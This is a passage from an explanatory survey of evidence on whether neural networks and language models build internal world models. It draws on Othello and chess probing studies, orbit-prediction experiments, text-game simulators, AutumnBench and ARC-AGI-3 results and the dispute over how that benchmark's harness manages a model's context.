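| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

For the Othello transformer, learning to predict moves left R unchanged and lowered D. This is surprising if the network carries a usable board.

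The random labels may partly explain the low D. Two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to get opposite labels as two completely different boards. A network that represented every square correctly might still give similar boards similar labels, which is sensible for almost any real task but lowers D. The low R is harder to reconcile with a correct representation of the board, because the network often gave different answers for two move orders that led to the same board.

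Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tend to confuse different boards that allow the same moves. The transformer's D was 0.46 for pairs of such boards and 0.63 for pairs that allow different moves. When the group trained networks to draw the board, they often drew a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right moves. Training had rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, and they seem to have learned only as much of the board as that required.

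In the same paper, however, the group also trained the networks on natural questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer that had learned Othello moves answered that question correctly 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for an untrained one. So it had learned something about the board that carries over to new tasks, even if 100 examples with arbitrary labels don't reveal it.

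### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

The best-known experiment in the paper imitates a step in the history of physics. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Newton explained the ellipse by a force that also applies to other problems:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained on orbits would make the same step.

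Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. The transformer predicted the orbits of new systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for the best-fitting formula for a set of numbers.

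The formulas made no physical sense. For one sample of solar systems, the program produced a formula in which force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula. As a check, the group gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method, which predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

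The experiment shows convincingly that a network can predict orbits accurately without representing force in a way that is easy to use. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This is less certain, because if the network's force predictions are poor, a search for formulas will fit the errors differently each time, and the five formulas may be poor evidence of how the network works.

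### What makes the law appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made every interval a separate token. The tokens start with random internal codes, so the network has to learn that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. The trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear reading of a coordinate explained 86 per cent of its variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. With positions this imprecise, the network can hardly calculate the distances it needs to work out the force.

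More data helps, but finer intervals need more of it. In a simpler experiment with waves, the unexplained share of the variation followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Ten times as many intervals therefore need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

The other remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up until the planet crashed into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. The network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs and then beat the version with intervals at every amount of data tested.

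Even so, Newton's law did not appear at first. When the network had 100 earlier positions in its context, linear probes of the network explained about 99.8 per cent of the variation in the measurements of the ellipse, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. When the researchers cut the context to two positions, the probes explained 99.9 per cent for the force and about 90 per cent for the ellipse.

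A little mechanics explains why two positions make the difference. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

r(next) ≈ 2 · r(now) − r(before) + a · (Δt)²

where a is the acceleration caused by the force. A network that sees only the last two positions has the first two terms and must work out the third. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. It also predicts better, because a long record averages out noise. The original network may therefore have lacked Newton's law because it had a better way to do its job.

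The paper shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent a force, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Liu and colleagues found the force using linear probes. They did not edit the internal states or apply the inductive bias probe, so it is still unknown whether their network would use the force in a new task. Their problem was also easier. Each system had one planet and a sun of fixed strength, so the network had to learn how force depends on distance but not on mass.

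### Chess against an opponent looking for errors

Balogh and Jelasity use an opponent to search for failures. They call a network sound if it never predicts an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 chess networks, using six sets of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest sets predicted legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time.

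Their program plays white against the network and makes only legal moves. It chooses the move after which the network's most likely illegal reply has the highest probability. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent for an opponent that moved at random.

Networks trained on games between people seemed much harder to beat. The program beat the one trained on 16 million such games only about 38 per cent of the time from openings in the training data. But its win rate rose to 67 per cent when games began with 20 random legal moves, and to 86 per cent when they began with 60 such moves. The network had apparently been steering games back to familiar positions.

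None of the 24 networks was sound, though soundness is a very strict standard. A network that makes one illegal move in 400 will make at least one in about 15 per cent of games in which it plays 65 moves, even without a hostile opponent. A person playing blindfold might not meet the standard either. The failures after random openings are more informative, because the rules of chess don't change in unfamiliar positions.

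The study also casts doubt on probes. When the program tried to force errors by making the board hard to read, it was often no more effective than random moves. In networks trained on the largest datasets, between 81 and 98 per cent of the illegal moves forced in this way were also illegal on the board that the probe read. These networks therefore usually contained a readable board that ruled out the move they predicted. Training networks to represent the board explicitly made almost no difference.

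Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board that their probes read from the chess network mostly plays no causal part in its predictions. Their study shows only that the board in the last layer doesn't control the move. The network could have used the board earlier, because after the last layer it only has to turn its internal state into a move. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting their edits in the middle of the network, and their probes became less accurate again in the last layer.

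### Heuristics or a world model

Some researchers think "world model" is the wrong description even of Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Adam Karvonen and others, which found that the network computes the board state using a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb. A hypothetical rule might mark a disc as changed whenever the last move was on one particular square and a certain neighbour was occupied. Hundreds of such rules could produce the right board almost every time without any general rule for trapping discs.

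This account is compatible with the edits by Li and colleagues, since the rules of thumb may explain how the network computes the board state, while the edits show that it then uses the result. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network can combine a world model with brittle shortcuts. They treat an approximate match with their definition as evidence of a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

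So the dispute is partly about words, but the two descriptions lead to different expectations. A network that applies general rules should do equally well in unusual positions, while one that relies on a collection of shortcuts should fail wherever it had too few training examples, as the chess networks did. Othello-GPT passed Li and colleagues' test with impossible boards, but they supplied those boards by editing the network's internal activations, so the test checked only the step from board to legal moves. The weakness may lie in the earlier step, working out the board from the list of moves.

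### From small networks to language models

Othello-GPT is good evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that a network trained only to predict the next token cannot form an internal model. Although it had no component designed to hold a board, it formed an internal model of the board that affects its predictions.

The Othello result is weaker evidence about what models learn from ordinary text. Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves determines the board exactly and the network was trained on 20 million games. Ordinary text leaves out most of the state of the world it describes and is sometimes wrong.

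Size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven existing types of model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. They also report that the models' internal representations of the board are very similar. This makes it unlikely that Othello-GPT was a fluke, although the models could also be similar because they share the same shortcuts. Earlier training on language did not help, and it often made the models worse when there was little Othello data. The error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. This is odd if they track the board well, since the second move is just another next move.

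Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that in general-purpose models, researchers can expect to find at most local world models, which work only for certain kinds of input. If so, a language model might model chess well and plumbing poorly, and no single experiment could show whether it "has a world model".

A system that has one internal model may be unable to form another. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both then receive reports about a new set of connections, and only one can turn the reports into a new map. Questions about the old map could not have revealed this difference, because the two systems answer all of them identically. Similarly, the board representation inside Othello-GPT shows that training produced a representation of one game, but not whether the finished network could learn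 another.

The failures of small networks don't transfer directly to language models either. The orbit network had to infer the law of gravity from lists of positions, whereas a language model was trained on textbooks that state it and can calculate step by step before it answers. Vafa and colleagues ran a small trial with three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force given for 10 of them, and had to predict the rest. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the predictions were poor.

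The task was simpler than it looked, because the masses don't change within one system. The outcome multiplied by the squared distance is therefore always the same number, and one known value is enough to calculate all the others. The law was probably in all three models' training data, but they mostly failed to recognise that it applied. The trial covered only five solar systems, too few to show how often this happens, and included no comparison with people. Newer models have since replaced all three.

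## Predicting what happens next in everyday and simulated worlds

The experiments on small networks do not show whether a language model trained on ordinary text learns how everyday objects behave. LeCun's best-known example is that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. In 2022 he argued that text does not teach this, and he predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it was.

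In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun explains why a model of the world matters. Someone driving beside a cliff knows that turning the wheel towards it will send the car over the edge. A learner without such a model would have to fall off thousands of times to find this out.

Later chatbots answer the table question correctly and can handle similar ones. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), GPT-4 correctly judged that it is usually easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. Taken literally, LeCun's prediction seems to have been wrong, although many later models also train on images and so don't test a claim about models trained only on text.

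One correct answer is still weak evidence of a world model. *From task structures to world models* explains that GPT-4 could have reached that answer either by comparing how plausible the two phrases sound, given which words tend to occur together, or by working out the forces between the objects. LeCun's question also became famous, so newer training data probably contains the solution. Varying the question would be more informative. If the object is a marble and the push is sudden, the table mostly slides away underneath it, and a model that has only learned that things move with tables will get this wrong.

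Questions whose correct answer is an unlikely sentence are especially useful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable one. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though the probability of the answer still affects their performance.

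Another weakness of short lists of trick questions is that a person who understands the world can still get some of them wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* reports how a five-year-old answered the questions that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, had put to GPT-3. She got 73 per cent right and GPT-3 got 63 per cent. One child is a very small sample, but anyone who takes GPT-3's score as proof that it had no model of the world has to explain why the child's score doesn't prove the same about her.

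### Predicting the next state

A simulator allows a much larger and stricter test. The tester gives the model the current state of a simulated world and an action, and the model predicts the next state:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A program then compares the prediction ŝₜ₊₁ with the state the simulator produces. If the agent is in a kitchen and opens a drawer, the model has to predict that the drawer is open and say what is in it. It can't predict the contents unless someone has told it what they are.

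In 2024, Wang and others tested whether language models could serve as simulators of this kind by prompting them to predict what each action would change in ByteSized32, a collection of text games. Li, Wang and colleagues note in *From Word to World* (2025) that such prompting often gave limited accuracy. The early studies also mostly scored single steps, which did not show whether a model would stay accurate through a whole episode.

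Li and colleagues tested longer sequences in five environments. Their main measure of a single step, shown in the table, is the percentage of predictions that exactly match the simulator's output, including whether the task is complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw either no examples or three. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, was first trained on recordings from the environment.

| Environment | Content | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen, after training |
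|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | School science tasks | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | Text adventure games | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | Shopping on a website | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | Calls to software tools | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Only the two Claude columns measure what a general model can do without further training. Claude's score on household tasks is far too high to come from guessing, but these columns probably understate models' knowledge. Without examples, GPT-5 matched the simulator 13.1 per cent of the time in SciWorld, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini matched it 40.7 per cent of the time. Three examples raised GPT-5's score to 49.4 per cent. That few examples show a model the simulator's wording but can't teach it much science.

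The results in the last column required a lot of extra training. Li and colleagues recorded 40,000 episodes in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop, with GPT-4o choosing the actions, and used a public set of 160,000 samples for StableToolBench. In ALFWorld and SciWorld they also gave the network a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see. Qwen's near-perfect scores there therefore show that it can keep track of a known world, but don't measure whether it can guess what is in a closed drawer.

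The trained network had learned more than particular floor plans. Agents succeeded about as often in its simulation of ALFWorld as in ALFWorld itself, even when the rooms had new layouts or were of a new type. This is further evidence against the claim that a network built to predict text cannot learn how actions change a state. But like Othello-GPT, the network was trained on one small, rule-governed world, so we can infer little from this result about what networks learn from ordinary text.

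### How errors build up in a simulation

A simulator must stay accurate for many steps because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If errors are independent, as in LeCun's argument about long answers, the probability of getting all n steps right is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy of each step. The table applies this formula to Qwen's scores. The last column gives the measured consistency ratio, averaged over seven agents.

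| Environment | Accuracy per step | No mistake in 10 steps | No mistake in 50 steps | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 99% | 94% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.60% | 87% | 49% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 3% | about 0 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 10% | about 0 | 0.67 |

To measure consistency, Li and colleagues let an agent attempt a task inside the simulated world and then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. GPT-5, for example, solved 68.2 per cent of SciWorld tasks directly. The actions it chose in the simulation solved 61.0 per cent when replayed, which gives a ratio of 0.89.

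The calculation is badly wrong for TextWorld. It implies that almost every ten-step simulation goes wrong, yet plans made in the simulation worked 92 per cent as often as plans made in the real game. One reason is that exact matching counts a harmless change of wording as an error. Another is that a plan can still work when the simulation is wrong about things the plan doesn't depend on. The tasks were also easy, since the agents solved 99.5 per cent of them in the real game.

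In WebShop, the errors did matter. The network struggled to predict which products a search would return, and an agent can't buy a product that exists only in the simulation. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The network seems to have learned how the shop works but not everything it sells, which it can't work out by reasoning.

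The simulated world was also less reliable for weaker agents, which do things a competent agent wouldn't. With a SciWorld simulator trained on 4,000 episodes of GPT-4o's play, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was only 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the same number of training episodes came from four different agents. The chess networks that failed after random openings had a similar weakness, because they had been trained mostly on sensible play.

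### Simulations as a help to agents

Simulation can be useful when a mistake is final. In WebShop, the episode ends as soon as the agent buys something. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulation predicted success. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent with up to two such checks, but only to 25.6 per cent with up to 50. Stronger agents gained much less from up to two checks: GPT-5 went from 51.0 to 53.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61 to 62. Claude's scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 tasks, so a gain of one point could easily be chance.

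Simulated experience can also replace some real experience in training. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated episodes did as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones. But the simulator had itself learned from tens of thousands of real episodes, so it reduces the total amount of real experience needed only if developers use it many times. In a separate experiment, agents that learned to predict states before learning to act had higher success rates after reinforcement learning in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

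All of these gains come from networks with extra training on the environment. They show that language models are a good starting point for building simulators, but not that they are already simulators without that training.

### Places, dates and colours inside large models

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for models of the world inside general language models by training linear probes on the internal activations of Llama 2 models. The probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of a place, or the date of a historical figure or event, from the activations for its name. Training on text had produced something like a map and a timeline, although nobody had given the models either one to copy.

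A map of this kind records facts that don't change. It meets half of the usual definition of a world model because it represents a state, but the probes did not test whether the network can work out how a state changes. For example, a network could place Paris and Lyon correctly and still lose track of someone travelling from one to the other.

Similar evidence exists for other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work from 2021 in which the relations between colour words inside text-only models matched those between colours in human perception. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of words such as "left" and "north" in a grid drawn with text characters. According to the survey, the result suggests that concepts learned from text have the same structure as the things they refer to. Structure is the right thing to look for because a model can learn that red is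 closer to orange than to blue without ever seeing red.

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) accept that language models represent spatial relations, the states of objects and some simple physical regularities. They object that the training objective doesn't require these representations to stay consistent when an action changes the state. They seem right about the objective, but Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn to keep a state up to date without that requirement.

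In July 2026, Gurnee and others studied representations that a model can put into words. A verbal report has one advantage over a probe, because the information must reach the part of the network that produces text. But a model that can state something may not be able to use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one, in ways that no person who could define it would. A model might likewise report that a cup is on a table and then fail to account for the cup when the table moves.

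### Physics questions and impossible videos

Written physics questions are easy to give to a language model, but they may leave out the hard part. The Force Concept Inventory is a 30-item questionnaire that physics teachers use to find out whether students understand Newtonian mechanics or only remember formulas. *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on a text version. The researcher had to replace the figures in 20 of the items with written descriptions, with major changes in seven. Describing a diagram in words involves deciding which parts of it matter, so the model no longer has to. The questionnaire is also well known, so its items were probably in the training data.

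*AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) tests whether models can work out an object's affordances, or the uses it allows, from its physical properties. This is one way to avoid testing only memorised answers. A model may know that hammers drive nails because it has read so, but it has to reason a little more to see that a heavy, flat-bottomed saucepan could also drive a nail.

Videos allow a more direct test of physical expectations. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a method borrowed from research on infants. The tester shows two similar scenes, one of which includes something physically impossible, such as a ball rolling through a wall. A baby who understands solid objects should be more surprised by the impossible scene. For a video model, surprise can be measured as the difference between what it predicted and what came next. A system without any understanding would pick out the impossible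 scene half the time.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), a group that includes LeCun, used this method to compare three types of system. One was V-JEPA, a network trained on ordinary videos with parts hidden. It predicts an abstract representation of the hidden part rather than the missing pixels. V-JEPA showed an understanding of several physical principles, including that objects keep their shape and continue to exist when something hides them. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that could take video as input, scored closer to chance.

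This is good evidence for LeCun's view that the choice of what to predict matters, since V-JEPA beat other networks that had also learned from video. It is weaker evidence against language models, because they had to give their judgements in text, whereas the video network's surprise was measured directly from its predictions. A language model might detect something odd without this showing in its answer. The language models in the study are also at least a year and a half old, and several generations have replaced them.

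### Whether text contains enough

LeCun has stated his views more firmly since 2022. He left Meta after 12 years and founded a company, AMI, to build world models that predict in abstract representations. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he dismisses the idea that developers could reach superintelligence by scaling up language models, adding synthetic data and refining their reinforcement learning. He also thinks it is harder to reach dog-level intelligence than to get from there to human-level intelligence.

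LeCun's case for a different architecture starts with the difficulty of predicting video. A language model can give a probability to each of the roughly 100,000 possible next tokens. A video has infinitely many plausible next frames, and LeCun said in the Lex Fridman interview that nobody knew how to represent a probability distribution over them properly. Predicting an abstract representation avoids this problem because the system can ignore details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. In LeCun's design, the world model fills in what the system cannot currently perceive and predicts the states that imagined sequences of actions would lead to, so the system can compare several plans internally and choose the best.

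LeCun also says, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through vision as the largest language model has through text, and that blind children get theirs through touch. The comparison shows that children have a rich source of information that text-only models lack. How much of it they need is still unclear, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and a single sentence can sum up what someone learned in a year.

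Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, raises a different objection in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges and apples are. A language model could reject it by treating "the fridge" and "the apple" as separate grammatical categories and learning which can go inside which. Spiegel thinks language models mostly learn rules like this, which describe how words are used and involve no understanding of objects. He argues that next-token training will favour anything easier to learn than a world model.

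But rules for words are often harder to learn. With 10,000 objects there are about 50 million pairs, and a model relying on such rules would need to learn which object in each pair fits inside the other. If it instead learns a rough size for each object, it needs only 10,000 numbers to answer correctly for most pairs, including pairs it has never read about. By Spiegel's principle that training favours the easier solution, the network should then represent size. The same principle is a reason to expect shortcuts wherever a few word patterns are enough.

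In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes how text could teach a model how actions change things. People write about events, actions and their consequences, so predicting the next word sometimes requires predicting what an action will cause. To continue "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", the model must predict an outcome, and to continue "The glass lay in pieces because she had", it must infer the action. Text contains some of this information because its writers have seen glasses fall.

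Alaswad and colleagues reply that the same sentence can describe many different situations, so a model cannot always recover the situation from the words, and more text may not help. Their evidence is FLUX, a game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. Agents trained by reinforcement learning that could see the game's exact state won about 79 per cent of the time, while language models that worked from text won 11 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the trained agents had both practised the game and seen its exact state. The researchers had also built the game's simulator from the written rules, so in this case the text did contain everything needed to predict what would happen next.

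FLUX is an invented game, though, so its designers could write down every rule. LeCun was probably wrong that text cannot teach a model what happens to an object on a moving table, but his larger claim is about skills such as a cat's ability to land on a narrow fence. Nobody has written down everything the cat knows about doing that, and a written question can't test such skills.

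## Learning how an unfamiliar environment works

FLUX provided the rules of its game in writing, so the models only had to read them. A harder test withholds the rules, so the player has to work out how the world behaves by acting and watching what happens. Success would count against two of the criticisms made in 2022, because the language model has to form a model of a small world and do so while in use.

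### Exploring first, answering later

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general method for such tests, WorldTest, and a set of problems, AutumnBench. The problems take place in 43 small worlds, each a grid of coloured cells. Some resemble Atari games, some imitate real processes such as plant growth, and some are strategy games such as Nim. Chance affects what an action does in 17 of the worlds. Each world has three types of question, which makes 129 tasks.

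Each task starts with free exploration. The player can press an arrow key, click on a cell, wait for one step or reset the world to its starting state. No action earns points, and the player decides when to stop. The player knows what type of question will follow, but not its details.

In an invented world of the plant-growing type, a seed lies in a strip of soil and a click drops water on it. Each drop makes the plant grow by one cell, but only if at least three steps have passed since the previous drop. A player who clicks at every step sees the plant grow once and then stop, and may conclude that it is fully grown. To find the real rule, the player has to try waiting. Resetting the world and repeating the same clicks with different pauses then helps confirm it.

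The question comes as a modified version of the world, in one of three forms.

| Question | What the player does | Example for the plant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watches a sequence with parts hidden, then picks the missing part of the last frame from six options | How tall is the plant behind the grey patch? | 1 if right, otherwise 0 |
| Change detection | Keeps playing while one rule changes, then reports the step at which it changed | The plant starts to grow after every drop | 1 for the exact step, less for a later one, 0 for an earlier one |
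| Planning | Brings part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets | Make the plant exactly four cells tall | 1 for success, otherwise 0 |

Warrier and colleagues write this step as a function:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

Here M is the original world, ξ the details of the question, M′ the modified world, R the scoring rule and H the number of steps. Only the player's actions in M′ affect the score, so testers can compare people with models without examining a network's activations or grading an explanation. Asking several kinds of question also helps testers identify players who have learned only one useful trick. Someone who knows that slow clicking works could pass the planning question, but would probably not notice when the pauses stop mattering.

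### How people and models explored

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B. People watched a moving picture, while the models received each grid as a list of colour names, along with everything that had happened so far. People outscored all five models in every world and on every type of question. People's scores were close to the maximum, while the models often failed.

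However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile among the 20 people who attempted it, a choice meant to allow for participants who made little effort. On a planning problem, where the score is 0 or 1, humans therefore get full marks if five of the 20 succeed. Each model had one attempt. The study therefore shows that capable, attentive people beat the models of 2025, but not how the average participant compared with them.

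The records of how each player explored give more evidence about the cause. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 environments, Qwen in 8, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 4 and o3 in 3. People reset at least once in all 43. Far more people than models tried each environment, so it is fairer to compare how often they reset, and people did so more often than the models' average in 33. Resetting and waiting each made up 12.5 per cent of people's actions, while the two together made up less than 7 per cent of any model's and 2.1 per cent of Claude's. These shares count distinct actions, though, so a model that clicks on many different parts of the grid lowers its share of resets.

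After a reset, people tended to repeat more of what they had just done than the models did. The overlap between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.637 for people and 0.188 to 0.360 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to test a guess about a rule. People's actions also became predictable sooner, which Warrier and colleagues take as a sign of learning. This is weak evidence by itself, since a player stuck in a loop is predictable too.

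The models also had a problem that better exploration would not have solved. On masked-frame questions, they sometimes identified contradictions between the new frames and the rules they had inferred, but still answered according to the old rules.

Warrier and colleagues don't claim that resets caused the higher scores. Testing this would take an experiment, such as removing the reset button for people or instructing models to use it. They do suggest that more than a shortage of computing power limits the models, because the average score rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive in only 25 of the 43 worlds. But the five models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of computing power.

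### From fixed puzzles to games

ARC-AGI, a better-known series of tests, shows how models have progressed at working out new rules. The AI researcher François Chollet created it in 2019, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation maintains it. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new input.

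Chollet built the series to measure how well a system learns something new. He argues that existing tests mostly reward knowledge, which a model trained on vast amounts of text acquires easily, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Solving the puzzles requires only basic concepts that almost everyone has.

The first version of ARC remained difficult for years. The winning system in a 2024 competition with tight limits on computing scored 55.5 per cent, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Scores rose much faster on the second version, whose puzzles combine rules in more complex ways. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent that December.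 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

Familiarity with the puzzle format can help a lot, even without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules, guided by detectors for common visual patterns. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. That is more than four times o3's score, although o3 was tested on different puzzles and was not built specifically for this kind of task.

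In fixed puzzles, the solver gets all the evidence at once, so they also leave out half of what AutumnBench tests. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore consists of games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report written while the games were in development, lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities they require. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a choice of actions, with no instructions or stated goal. Later levels combine what the player discovered in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition.

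### Why the number of actions counts

A player with enough time can find a solution by chance without learning anything. In an early six-game trial of ARC-AGI-3, the organisers ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that a system could take up to 96,000 steps in one game.

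The released version makes efficiency part of the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides a player's actions into exploration, which reveals how the game works, and execution, which carries out a plan. Both count. If people typically need h actions for a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

s = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels carry more weight. *VISTA* (2026) adds that the total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a very efficient start doesn't make up for an unfinished game.

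Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A system uses as many actions as people do on the first level, twice as many on the second, and never finishes the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, and its game score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 6, or 25 per cent. A system that finished every level of every game but always took ten times as many actions as people would score 1 per cent, so a very low score does not always mean that a system failed to finish levels.

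Only actions count against the score, so thinking carries no penalty. A reset counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains, and it restarts only the current level. The careful repetition that people used in AutumnBench would therefore lower their score here.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores were then measured against the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize later changed the baseline to roughly the median player, which may be why Opus 4.6 leads the revised launch results with 0.50 per cent.

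People had solved every game, though not necessarily every game each person tried. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The squared formula also sharply lowers people's scores for extra actions, so someone who finished every level with 44 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about 48 per cent.

Early models may also have failed partly because they had trouble reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. The copies were not exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. However, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder concludes that perception was not the obstacle. But people who build a harness for a game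 they know can include instructions on what to look for, so the model may still have trouble reading a new grid.

### What the model is allowed to remember

Everything a model learns during a game has to stay in its context. The rules for managing that context led to the main dispute about ARC-AGI-3.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private chain of thought after each action. Sol could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the context could hold about 42 grids.

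OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness so that the score would reflect the model, not the skill of the people who built software around it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet still rules out software that is designed for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use if testers report them and the cost, even though such settings make companies harder to compare.

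When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it therefore published two results, one with the Standard harness and one with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. The table shows why the published scores are easy to confuse.

| Model | Date | Games | Context management | Score |
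|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Semi-private | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
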